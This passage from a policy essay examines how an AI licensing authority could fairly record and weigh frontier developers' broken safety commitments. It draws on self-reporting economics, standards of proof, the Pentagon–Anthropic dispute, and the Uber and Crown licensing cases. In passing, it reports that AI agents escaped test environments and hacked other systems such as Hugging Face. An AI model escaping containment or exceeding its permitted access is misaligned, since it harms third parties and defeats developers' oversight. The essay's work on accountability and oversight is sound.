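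The problem arises because the company that faces severe consequences also does the measuring. Anthropic responded by removing most of the consequences. A government could instead keep the consequences and have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic's June proposals would partly do this by requiring large developers to give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models and unredacted risk reports.

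### When it pays to admit a breach

An authority will learn about many breaches only if companies admit them. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a rule-breaker has a reason to do so. In their model, someone who breaks a rule can report it and pay a penalty *r*. If they stay silent, the authority examines them with probability *p*, and they then pay a penalty *s*. They will report only if

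*r* ≤ *p* × *s*

Suppose a company has secretly skipped a promised test. If the authority finds out, it will delay the company's licence, which will cost the company $100 million. The company thinks it has a 20% chance of being found out, so it expects silence to cost $20 million, and it will confess only if confessing costs no more than that. Even if the authority reduced the cost to $80 million in return for a confession, the company would still keep quiet.

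When a breach is unlikely to be discovered, the penalty for admitting it therefore has to be much lower than the penalty for being caught. An authority needn't offer much of a reduction to a company that admits it failed to publish a report, because anyone can see that. If the authority had only a 5% chance of discovering a skipped internal test, it would have to cut the penalty by 95%. Kaplow and Shavell also argue that a confession should earn a large reduction when investigators have little evidence and a small one when they already have plenty. On that view, a company that confesses after a journalist has started asking questions should get little credit.

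In the model, these discounts don't encourage people to break rules. The company in the example expected to lose $20 million by skipping the test, and it still expects to lose $20 million if the authority charges exactly that for confessing. The authority also saves the cost of investigating everyone who confesses. If $20 million is too little to deter companies, the authority has to improve its chances of detection or make concealment more expensive.

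Kaplow and Shavell thought the discounts offered in practice were often too small to persuade people to report. They also noted that some people don't realise they have broken a rule, which is quite likely when a company's framework is ambiguous.

A licensing authority that simply counted breaches would treat developers no more leniently for reporting their own. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that it had finished some evaluations three days late. That delay would go on its record, while a competitor that hid the same delay would have a clean record.

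A licensing authority can't always reward a company for admitting that it broke a commitment. It has to protect the public, so it can't license a company that it knows to be dangerous. If a company admits that it has no effective way to stop people from stealing its models, refusing the licence may be right even though it will discourage other companies from being as frank. For less serious breaches, the authority can reward frankness without putting the public at greater risk, because a company that reports its own mistakes is also a safer choice than one that hides them.

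### A legal minimum for every company

Most of these difficulties would be smaller if the law required the same basic safeguards of every large developer. Companies would know the rules in advance, and none could escape them by promising less. Such a law would also address what Anthropic called "a collective action problem" when it revised its policy in 2026. Gallagher argues that the old policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

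*Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025) proposes a strict minimum. Regulators would define each level of risk by listing tasks that a model at that level can perform, and would specify in advance what a developer has to do when a model reaches it. Audits, fines and licences would back up these rules. Ayobami's precedent is bank stress tests, which estimate whether a bank could survive a recession. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks designed their own scenarios. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the Federal Reserve began to set them, although banks could still use their own models to work out the results.

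According to Gallagher, the policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules is arguably a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and technologists should lead. Anthropic's experience gives this some support. Within two and a half years it came to see central parts of its own 2023 rules as mistaken, and a legislature might have taken much longer to correct them. Gallagher accepts that policymakers probably shouldn't write the technical standards, but doesn't think companies should either. In American accounting, an expert nonprofit writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees it.

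A legal minimum could also be too low to achieve much. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Karnofsky has observed that policymakers are much more willing to require what developers already do. If that is right, an authority that treats broken promises too harshly could do lasting damage, because companies would promise and do less, leaving lawmakers with weaker practices to copy.

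Companies also try to shape the legal minimum. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned the company's June proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices, and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this reply, arguing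 that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it wants.

Flexible standards also leave firm A's problem unsolved, because the developer that promises the most in its framework still has the most promises to break. One compromise, based on the stress tests, is for the law to set the tasks and let developers choose the methods. Anthropic's June proposals are fairly close to this. Every developer above a certain size would have to test its models for the same four kinds of catastrophic risk and publish a summary of the results, but could choose how to run the tests. Officials could then judge all developers on the same legally required work. They could treat broken promises that went beyond that minimum as minor, unless the developer had misled people about them.

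## How a record of breaches could be established fairly

An authority that counts serious broken promises against a developer must be able to show that the developer broke them. Today it would find mostly accusations. Without a fair way to test those accusations, officials would have to ignore the record or let a company's most persistent critics decide what goes into it.

### Seven steps for each alleged breach

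An authority could take every alleged breach through the same steps, in this order:

1. Fix the text. Officials find the version of the policy that was in force on the day in question, footnotes included, and ask the company to confirm it. Otherwise they may judge a release in February by a rule that the company adopted in April.
2. Identify the act. They write down what the company did or failed to do, when, and with which model. Nobody can prove or rebut an entry that says only that a company "neglected safety".
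3. Settle any disputed wording. They decide what the rule required before they consider what happened afterwards. Once a model has broken into another company's systems, the strictest reading of a rule starts to look like the obvious one.
4. Hear the company. They send it the draft entry and the evidence, and give it time to reply. If they skip this, they will make mistakes that the company could have corrected in an afternoon.
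5. Judge materiality. They decide how much the breach mattered to safety or to the licence. Otherwise a report that came three days late and a hidden test result each count as one breach.
6. Record any remedy. They note what the company has fixed and whether the same people are in charge. Without this, the entry may describe a company that has since changed, and companies have less reason to change.
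7. Set a date when the entry expires. Without one, the oldest companies will tend to have the worst records, and officials will rely on conduct that no longer predicts much.

An entry's expiry period should normally run from the day the breach ended, because otherwise a slow investigation would make the consequences last longer. If the company hid the breach, the period should run from the day the authority found out. Otherwise, a company could avoid an entry by hiding the breach until the period had passed.

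The officials who investigate an alleged breach should not also decide whether it happened. People who have spent months building a case are poor judges of its strength. US federal law separates the two jobs in many formal hearings but exempts decisions on initial licences, so a law on AI licensing would have to require the separation explicitly.

### Where the evidence could come from

| Source | What it shows best | Main weakness |
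|---|---|---|
| The company's own reports | Missed deadlines, tests it ran, incidents | The company chooses what to admit |
| Watchdogs' archives | What a policy said and when it changed | Watchdogs can't see inside the company, and they choose their targets |
| Outside auditors | Whether the company did what it said | The company often picks the auditor and controls its access |
| Insiders | Concealment, and who decided what | They see only part of the picture, may have a grievance and risk their jobs |
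| Regulators and courts | Conclusions reached after the company has answered | They are slow, and consider only what the law covers |

A company's report about itself is most convincing when it admits something unflattering. SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days of discovering them. The law exempts those reports from public records requests, so a federal licensing authority would need an agreement with the state to see them.

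Watchdogs' archives help mainly with the first step. An authority could do this step cheaply itself by saving a dated copy of every developer's policies each day. It would then not have to rely on campaign groups to notice changes.

Auditors can find out much more about what happened. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR for an independent audit, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. But a company that invites an auditor can usually also limit what the auditor sees.

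Auditors' independence is also hard to guarantee in such a small field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice, calls for a stronger system of evaluation in California. One member of its writing group has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. That doesn't discredit their work, but auditors who may soon want a job at the company they are auditing should have to disclose this.

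### Allegations, investigations and findings

An allegation is a claim that a company broke a commitment, and a lawsuit is still an allegation even when a state files it. An investigation shows only that officials think there is something worth examining. An adjudicated finding is a conclusion that a court or regulator reaches after the company has had a chance to answer.

A suit under SB 53 would be the most direct way to establish whether a developer broke its safety framework. If the California Attorney General brought one, a court would have to decide what the framework required and what the company did. No such case is known. The November suit against OpenAI relies on other laws, so California could win it without a ruling on whether OpenAI followed its framework.

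The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the inquiry on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. By mid-October the agency had confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. It wanted internal records on safety incidents, privacy policies and the risks of autonomous AI (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic has said that the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

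The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and has long used this power against companies that break voluntary promises. No general federal law required American websites to publish privacy policies, but the FTC treated a company's failure to follow its published policy as deception. Facebook settled such charges in a 2012 order without admitting them. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle claims that it had violated the order.

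Safety frameworks fit this pattern less well. Under the FTC's long-standing test, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning it is likely to affect their choices. Someone who subscribes to a chatbot for help with spreadsheets probably didn't choose it for its threshold on biological weapons. A business customer that chose a model because of the developer's promises about testing would fit the test better.

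The FTC can find that a company engaged in deception without proving that it meant to mislead anyone, so a licensing authority should be careful with such a finding, which could describe an honest mistake. A settlement without an admission is even weaker evidence. It shows what the company agreed to do next, and if the company then breaks the agreement, that is good evidence of how it treats binding obligations.

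According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption excludes such testing from the AI Act. If they are right, the Commission could end its investigations without deciding whether either company had been careless.

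A licensing authority should make applicants disclose open investigations, then look into the underlying facts itself. It shouldn't count an open investigation against an applicant, because any official with the power to open one could then delay a company's licence just by doing so.

### How much proof is enough

In *Steadman v. SEC* (1981), the US Supreme Court considered how strong the evidence must be before an agency ends someone's career. The Securities and Exchange Commission had found that Steadman, who ran a group of mutual funds, committed fraud, and it had permanently barred him from working with investment advisers. He argued that a sanction this severe required "clear and convincing" evidence, especially as the evidence of his intentions was circumstantial. The Court ruled against him by seven votes to two, holding that Congress had chosen the ordinary civil standard for formal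 agency hearings. The agency therefore only had to show that the misconduct was more likely than not to have happened.

British courts use the same standard in civil cases. The House of Lords confirmed in 2008 that it doesn't rise with the seriousness of the allegation, although judges may consider how unlikely the alleged conduct was to begin with. Some American states require stronger proof. California's courts require clear and convincing evidence before the state can take away a doctor's licence, though they have accepted the ordinary standard for some business licences.

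The ordinary standard of proof allows a lot of mistakes. If an authority records ten breaches and is 60% sure of each, it should expect about four of the entries to be wrong. The authority could be almost certain that the company had broken at least one promise without being sure which. Each entry should therefore state how strong the evidence was.

A finding of concealment should probably require stronger proof, because it would damage a company far more than any other entry in the record and because officials can mistake an innocent omission for a cover-up. The ordinary standard of proof seems adequate for a late report or a missed test.

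### What an applicant can demand

Once a company has a US federal licence, section 558(c) of Title 5 of the US Code protects it. Before an agency starts proceedings to withdraw, suspend or revoke a licence, it must give the holder:

- written notice of the facts or conduct that may justify the action
- an opportunity to demonstrate or achieve compliance with all lawful requirements

If a licensed developer fell behind on its required security audits, the agency would have to notify it and let it catch up before trying to revoke the licence. A missed pre-release safety test is harder to remedy, because the developer can only run the test late and show that it now complies.

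Agencies can skip both steps if the licence holder acted wilfully, or if public health, interest or safety requires it. A developer that hid a dangerous test result would have acted wilfully, so this section wouldn't entitle it to a second chance. The safety exception is more worrying, since an agency could invoke it in almost any case about frontier AI. A licensing law could limit it to emergencies and require the agency to explain why it couldn't wait.

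A company applying for its first licence has much less protection than a licence holder. It does not get the second chance in section 558(c), and if its application is denied, it is generally entitled only to prompt notice and a brief statement of the grounds, unless the licensing law gives it a hearing. It also usually has to prove that it qualifies, so gaps in the evidence count against it, whereas an agency normally has to prove its case to revoke a licence.

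English courts also distinguish between losing a licence and being refused one. In *McInnes v Onslow-Fane* (1978), a man who had repeatedly failed to get a boxing manager's licence demanded reasons and a hearing. The court held that someone who stands to lose a licence must know the charges and have a chance to answer them, but that the board owed a mere applicant little more than an honest and unbiased decision. Legislation often gives applicants more protection. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority must send a firm a warning notice before it refuses an application or cancels a permission against the firm's wishes. The firm has at least 14 days to respond, and can take the final decision to an independent tribunal.

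Under this distinction, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would all count as first-time applicants when AI licensing began, although a refusal would shut down businesses that already serve huge numbers of people. The law should treat existing developers as licence holders, at least until the authority has decided their first applications.

### Unclear rules that the company wrote

When nothing else settles what an unclear contract term means, courts have long read it against whoever wrote it. This rule suits safety frameworks fairly well, because the company chose the words, could have made them clearer, and may have won praise from readers who took them in the stricter sense.

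A company that might lose its licence would probably ask for the benefit of the doubt that courts give defendants when a criminal law is unclear. It would have a much weaker claim than those defendants, because the principle protects people from vague rules written by the state, and the company wrote the vague rule itself.

When a commitment is ambiguous, an authority should begin with how an informed reader would have understood it on the day the company published it. The company's conduct in similar cases can help to show this. If two readings still seem equally good, the authority could fairly adopt the one less favourable to the company when deciding whether it kept its commitment, but not when deciding whether it was dishonest. For example, an internal memo that gave the company's narrower reading would be good evidence of sincerity, but not of what the public had reason to expect, since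 the public never saw it.

Interpreting unclear commitments against the companies that made them could lead companies to make clearer commitments, but also to promise less. A gentler method would be for officials to ask each developer to explain any ambiguous passages before its next release, and then hold it to the answer.

### Evidence that only the company holds

An authority often can't tell whether a company ran a test, or what the test found, without the company's own records. If the company must have a document and refuses to produce it, officials may reasonably infer, as courts do, that the document wouldn't have helped the company's case. But officials should first ask for the specific document, warn the company what they will conclude if it refuses, and offer to read sensitive security material in confidence.

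Requesting documents works only if officials know which ones to ask for, and they will often learn this from employees. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard it can be to judge what happens to such employees.

OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR. The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, and the three published a joint letter a week later.

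OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told Fortune that there was a pattern of misconduct but has not disclosed the details. It called the matter a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

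The three give different accounts of what led to their dismissals:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied publicly that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it didn't complete the request.
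- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping advanced models possible to monitor. The letter says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

They also deny leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to The Information, a news site. In their letter, they warn that OpenAI might use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors less access.

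Public evidence can't settle whether the dismissals were retaliation. The researchers' accounts are more specific than OpenAI's, and Wang's includes a detail that doesn't flatter her. But all three researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissals, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish a personnel file. An authority should record the episode as an allegation of retaliation and ask for the investigation report, the policies in force at the time, and the names of those who made the decision. It would also help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for similar conduct when no outside auditor was involved.

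SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report certain dangers or violations to the state Attorney General, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with the power to investigate or correct them. Outside evaluators such as METR aren't on that list, so disclosures to them may not be protected. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A licensing authority could adopt the same rule, since the employer holds most of the evidence about its own motives.

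Officials also need to protect the people who talk to them while still telling the company what the concerns are. In 1970, when the London gambling club Crockford's challenged the Gaming Board, the English Court of Appeal held that the board had to tell applicants enough about its concerns for them to respond, but didn't have to reveal its informants. If a company's safety team is small, even a summary of the concerns may identify the source. Officials could avoid this by asking for all the test results from a given quarter, as they might in a routine check, and finding the relevant one themselves.

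### Using a fitness finding to punish a critic

A government with the power to decide which companies deserve trust could use it to punish a critic. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic shows how this might happen, although it concerned military purchasing rather than a licence.

The Pentagon wanted contract terms that allowed it to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do business with the company, and the Pentagon then designated it a supply chain risk. So officials declared Anthropic untrustworthy after it refused to give up the two safety restrictions. A fitness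 test is meant to catch nearly the opposite case, in which a developer breaks its safety commitments.

Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled largely for the company on 27 August. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond before acting.

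Lin's account of the evidence reads like a list of things for a licensing authority to avoid:

- The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memo, which it wrote after two of the three actions the memo was supposed to justify.
- The memo's main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that it has no access to a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The company could have explained this if anyone had asked.
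- After the government backed away from that claim, the only factor it relied on that was unique to Anthropic was "trust", and it tied its distrust to the company's statements in the press.
- Officials didn't behave as if they believed in the danger. Days earlier Hegseth had suggested using a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, a senior official told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal.

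In the other case, however, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a 2018 supply chain law on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's views on regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed.

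The courts reviewed different orders under different laws, but they also disagreed about why the government had acted. The second ruling may not last. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

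A developer would need more protection in a licensing decision than in a purchasing decision. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own AI supplier. A company that loses one customer can look for others, but without a licence it can't sell to anyone.

The seven steps would help the government defeat a claim of retaliation, which requires showing that it would have made the same decision without the criticism. An authority that had written each entry at the time and sent it to the company could point to a file that predated the dispute. It would be much harder to prove that the criticism made no difference if the authority wrote its reasons afterwards, as the Pentagon did.

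But a careful file wouldn't stop officials from using real breaches selectively. Critics have accused most leading developers of breaking some commitment, so a hostile government could nearly always find something true to hold against a company. The best protection is probably for the authority to publish its decisions, with secrets removed, so a judge can see whether it excused the same breach in a friendlier company. The law should also list the kinds of conduct that count, and leave out public criticism and a general lack of "trust".

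### A file with four entries

Suppose a developer called Alder applies for a licence in January 2031, and a watchdog says Alder has broken four commitments. The authority stops counting minor breaches after three years, more serious ones after five, and concealment after ten.

Alder's policy promised a safety report within 30 days of each release. Alder released a model on 10 March 2027 and published the report on 30 April, 21 days late. Alder admits this, and has published every report since on the day of release. The authority recorded a minor breach, and the record expired on 30 April 2030.

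The policy required outside testing of "every new model". In September 2027 Alder released version 4.5 without it, arguing that an upgrade isn't a new model. But Alder had called its previous upgrade "our new model" and sent it for outside testing. Alder produced a genuine draft from 2026 that defined a new model as one trained from scratch. The authority decided that Alder had broken its commitment, because readers would have expected the test, but accepted that the mistake was sincere. Outside testers examined version 4.5 in November 2027 and found nothing serious. The entry stays on the record until November 2032.

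**An announced revision.** On 1 June 2028 Alder prominently announced that it was dropping a promise to get outside approval before its largest training runs. It began such a run in August. The authority stops once it has established which text was in force, because the promise no longer applied when Alder acted. It records no breach, but keeps both versions of the policy on file in case somebody later shows that the run began before the revision.

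In January 2028 an internal test at Alder suggested that a model could substantially help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In its published report, Alder said that no test had raised such a concern. An employee alerted the authority in November 2029. Officials requested every biological test from that quarter and found the result and an executive's email ordering its removal from the report. Alder replied that the test was faulty. This was possible, so an outside auditor repeated the test and got a similar result. Alder has since published the original result, but the executive still approves its safety reports. The authority finds clear and convincing evidence of concealment. The entry runs until November 2039.

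The watchdog counted four broken commitments, but the authority found three breaches, two of which are still on record when Alder applies. The late report would matter again only if Alder had kept publishing late.

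## Refusal, conditions or closer supervision

The authority in the Alder example has two live entries against the company, one for concealment, and still has to decide whether to license it. It could refuse automatically, presume that Alder is unfit unless the company proves otherwise, weigh the record against everything else it knows, or grant a licence with conditions and closer supervision. Regulators in London and Melbourne have used versions of most of these options with large companies they had found unfit.

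### Four possible consequences

Automatic refusal leaves no room for negotiation, so a large company can't argue that it is too important to lose, and every company knows the consequence of a breach beforehand. The rule suits conduct that hardly any fit company would engage in, such as sending the authority faked test results. When the rule produces a wrong result, it is usually because the company has changed since the breach or the breach was minor. Officials may also become reluctant to record a breach if they know that doing so will close a business.

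A presumption of unfitness requires the company to prove that it is fit, which makes sense because the company holds most of the evidence about itself. If it has replaced the people responsible and repaired its systems, it can show this. But a presumption favours companies that are good at producing evidence. A rich developer can hire consultants, appoint distinguished directors and write a long reform plan, and officials may mistake these for reform.

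Most existing fitness criteria allow officials to weigh the record with other factors, which lets them treat a hidden test result differently from a late report. But officials may excuse every breach, because each one looks small beside the value of the company's products. They may then never refuse a licence to a company with a steady stream of moderate breaches.

Conditions let a useful company keep working and give officials evidence they would never get by refusing a licence. But they can also leave an unfit company in charge while everyone assumes the supervisor would notice a problem. Officials are also tempted to impose conditions to avoid a hard decision, which is a bad reason to choose them.

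### Uber in London

Transport for London (TfL), which licenses the city's minicab companies, gave Uber a five-year licence in 2012 and refused to renew it in September 2017. *Chief Magistrate grants Uber London probationary licence* (2018), a note from Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers represented TfL, lists the main grounds for the refusal. Uber had misled TfL and the High Court about how it took bookings, and had failed to report complaints of criminal behaviour by its drivers. Companies in the Uber group had also used software called Greyball to evade officials in other jurisdictions.

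Uber at first attacked the decision and suggested that TfL had "caved in" to special interests. By the time its appeal reached Westminster Magistrates' Court in June 2018, the company accepted that TfL had been right and argued only that Uber had changed since. The court agreed on both points and granted Uber a licence for 15 months instead of the usual five years, so that TfL could test the new arrangements. According to Engadget, Uber had to produce an assurance report twice a year, appoint three non-executive directors and give a month's notice of major changes to its business.

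The magistrate could grant Uber a short licence only because she had found that it was fit on the day of the hearing. Many people called this a probationary licence, but she had no power to license a company that merely might become fit. Both sides accepted that limit in *The Queen on the Application of UCG v Westminster Magistrates’ Court* (Burnett and Supperstone, 2019), where the judges rejected a taxi drivers' group's argument that she had exceeded it.

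The new arrangements soon failed. Between August 2018 and January 2019, 24 people exploited a flaw in Uber's app to put their own photos on other drivers' accounts, and carried passengers on 14,788 trips. In September 2019 TfL gave Uber a two-month licence while it asked for more information, and that November it again refused Uber a licence. TfL acknowledged in *Uber London Limited found to be not fit and proper* (2019) that Uber had improved its culture and now dealt with officials openly, but it had no confidence that similar failures wouldn't happen again.

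Uber appealed and won a second time. Westminster Magistrates’ Court (2020) set out the evidence that persuaded it:

- KPMG, which Uber had hired, and PA Consulting, which TfL had hired, both found that Uber had fixed the weaknesses in how it changed its software.
- Regulatory breaches had fallen from 55 in the third quarter of 2018 to four in the second quarter of 2020.
- Uber's board had ordered staff to find the causes of the failures and put them right. The judge called the board's interventions critical to his decision.
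- Two senior witnesses admitted the failures frankly. One described an early audit of the photo fraud as "a disaster".
- Uber had given TfL the wrong impression that it had solved the photo problem, but the judge put this down to "misplaced optimism" and found no cover-up.

The fall in breaches is weaker evidence than it looks, because London spent much of that last quarter in lockdown, when far fewer people took minicabs, and the judgment gives no rate per trip. The agreement between the two consultants was much better evidence, because one of them worked for the other side.

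TfL's head of licensing still thought it was too early to be confident. The judge replied, in effect, that fitness is not "a test of perfection", and gave Uber 18 months with conditions. He added that some breaches are serious enough to prove unfitness by themselves, but he didn't think Uber's were. Gouriet and Holland, in *Uber and the fit and proper person test*, objected that Uber had committed the breaches during the licence meant to test it. They had represented the taxi trade in the case, but their objection is a good one, because a trial period means little if a company that fails it gets another.

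But the trial had partly worked. TfL refused Uber a licence in 2017 mainly because it couldn't trust the company, and in 2019 mainly because Uber's systems were weak. In March 2022 TfL granted Uber a 30-month licence (Engadget, *Uber secures 30-month London taxi license*, 2022).

The Mayor of London (2018) and TfL's *Uber London Limited licensing decision* (2019) credited TfL's first refusal to license Uber with forcing the company to change. The Mayor and TfL had an interest in saying so, but the timing supports them, since Uber was still disputing TfL's complaints in January 2018. Neither refusal stopped Uber from operating, though. The law let it continue during its appeals, which took nine and ten months, so each refusal in effect gave Uber a deadline to change.

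### Crown in Melbourne

The misconduct at Crown Melbourne, which runs the city's casino, was worse and lasted longer. In October 2021 a royal commission under Ray Finkelstein found that Crown had facilitated or ignored money laundering, underpaid casino tax, exploited gamblers and given regulators false information. It found Crown unsuitable to hold its licence, but did not recommend cancelling it immediately.

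The Royal Commission into the Casino Operator and Licence, in *The path to suitability*, gave two reasons against closing Crown's casino. Closure might do serious harm to Victoria's economy and to innocent people. More importantly, the commission believed Crown had the will and capacity to reform.

Finkelstein was sceptical of the first argument as Crown made it. The directors' lawyers had written to the responsible minister, warning that more than 11,000 employees might lose their jobs. Finkelstein called the letter "chutzpah", because Crown would have brought any job losses on itself. He also expected another operator to take over such a profitable business.

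He took guidance on reform from an English case about three London gaming clubs that had lost their licences and then changed owners. The Court of Appeal held that the court hearing their appeal should have considered whether the clubs had changed. It also held that some wrongdoing is so flagrant that no restructuring can restore public confidence. Otherwise, owners could run a club disgracefully, make a lot of money, and sell the company once it lost its licence.

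Finkelstein didn't want an unsuitable company in sole charge of a casino. The law already allowed the regulator to suspend the licence and bring in an outside manager, but he feared that this would stop Crown's reforms, because many of the people carrying them out would probably have to work for the manager. He instead proposed a Special Manager, who could give binding directions and veto decisions while Crown's own executives ran the business. Crown would lose the licence after two years unless the regulator was "clearly satisfied" that it was suitable.

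This combined three of the four consequences. Crown kept its licence under close supervision, the regulator presumed it unfit until it proved otherwise, and its licence would be cancelled automatically if it failed to do so. It also created a lawful status for a company that was unfit but might become fit again, which London's law lacked.

Stephen O'Bryan became Special Manager on 1 January 2022. A new regulator, the Victorian Gambling and Casino Control Commission (VGCCC), started work the same day, and parliament later raised the maximum fine from A$1 million to A$100 million. The regulator soon discovered that nobody had required Crown to plan for losing its licence. VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2024) describes the "Plan B" that followed. Parliament strengthened the powers of a replacement manager, Crown and its owners agreed to cooperate with a handover, and a commercial adviser stood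 ready to take over. The regulator wanted to avoid ever facing a casino operator that was "too big to fail".

In March 2024 the VGCCC declared itself clearly satisfied that Crown Melbourne was suitable. According to its *Decision and Reasons for Decision* (2024), the investment company Blackstone had bought the Crown group, and Crown Melbourne had a new board with a majority of independent directors. Gamblers now had to set limits before using the poker machines. Crown had paid A$250 million in fines to the regulator, and O'Bryan had found no sign of the earlier systemic misconduct. Crown had also started to cooperate. Its conduct in the first disciplinary cases "did not indicate a suitable entity", so an earlier decision might well have gone against it.

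Crown has broken rules since. The regulator, the VGCCC, censured Crown over 32 customers who gambled on poker machines past their limits or with cards linked to accounts that weren't in their legal names (VGCCC, *Crown Melbourne censured*, 2025). It also fined Crown A$100,000 because a person Crown had excluded gambled there for nearly 15 hours. Crown's staff learned of this only when a VGCCC inspector told them (VGCCC, *Decision and reasons for decision*, 2025). In a third case, the regulator fined Crown A$2 million because 242 excluded people had placed bets between October 2023 and May 2024. It blamed failures in Crown's systems and found no deliberate disregard of the rules (Business News Australia, *Crown Melbourne fined $2m after 242 excluded gamblers manage to evade detection*).

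These breaches are minor compared with a decade of money laundering, but some were already happening when the regulator declared itself satisfied after two years of exceptionally close supervision. A supervisor can therefore miss a control that doesn't work, even after establishing that the company has stopped being dishonest.

Sydney used the approach that Finkelstein had rejected. Tupikova (2026) reported in *The Star Sydney Stays Suspended* that the Star casino's licence was still suspended in September 2026 and that the authorities had extended the outside manager's term to June 2027. The two companies differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that Melbourne's method is better.

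### What would change for an AI developer

The harm from minicabs and casinos mostly falls on a few people at a time, so a regulator can learn from early breaches and tighten the rules. A frontier model could do catastrophic harm in one incident, so copying several features of these cases would be riskier for AI.

Uber carried on as normal for a total of 19 months while it appealed. A developer could train and release several models in that time. A licensing law could let a refused developer keep selling its existing models during an appeal, but stop it from starting large training runs or releasing more capable models. Customers would lose little, and the refusal would still have some force.

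A Special Manager at a developer would need the power to veto training runs and releases, because directions given afterwards might come too late. The manager would also need technical staff who could check the company's tests, and few people who haven't worked for a developer have those skills. Two years is a long time in this industry, so the deadline for reform should probably be the start of the next major training run rather than a fixed date.

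If a regulator refused a developer a licence, a caretaker could probably keep its existing models running for hospitals, companies and other customers who depend on them, provided that the developer had documented its systems and agreed to hand them over. The caretaker would struggle to continue the research, since the researchers could leave, but regulators usually refuse an unfit company a licence in order to stop its research.

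An AI developer could offer fairly direct equivalents of the evidence that helped Uber. It could show that the authority's evaluator agreed with its own, that it now skips fewer promised tests per release, and that its board intervened without officials demanding it.

### The costs of the two errors

An authority can mistakenly refuse a fit company, which deprives the public of the products, research and competition the company would have provided, or mistakenly license an unfit one, which exposes the public to harm. *C* is the loss from the first mistake, *H* is the harm from the second, and *p* is the probability that the company is unfit, estimated from its record and whatever else officials know.

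If the authority refuses, it makes a mistake only when the company is fit, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. If it grants the licence, it makes a mistake only when the company is unfit, and the expected cost is *p* × *H*. Refusal is the better choice when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which rearranges to

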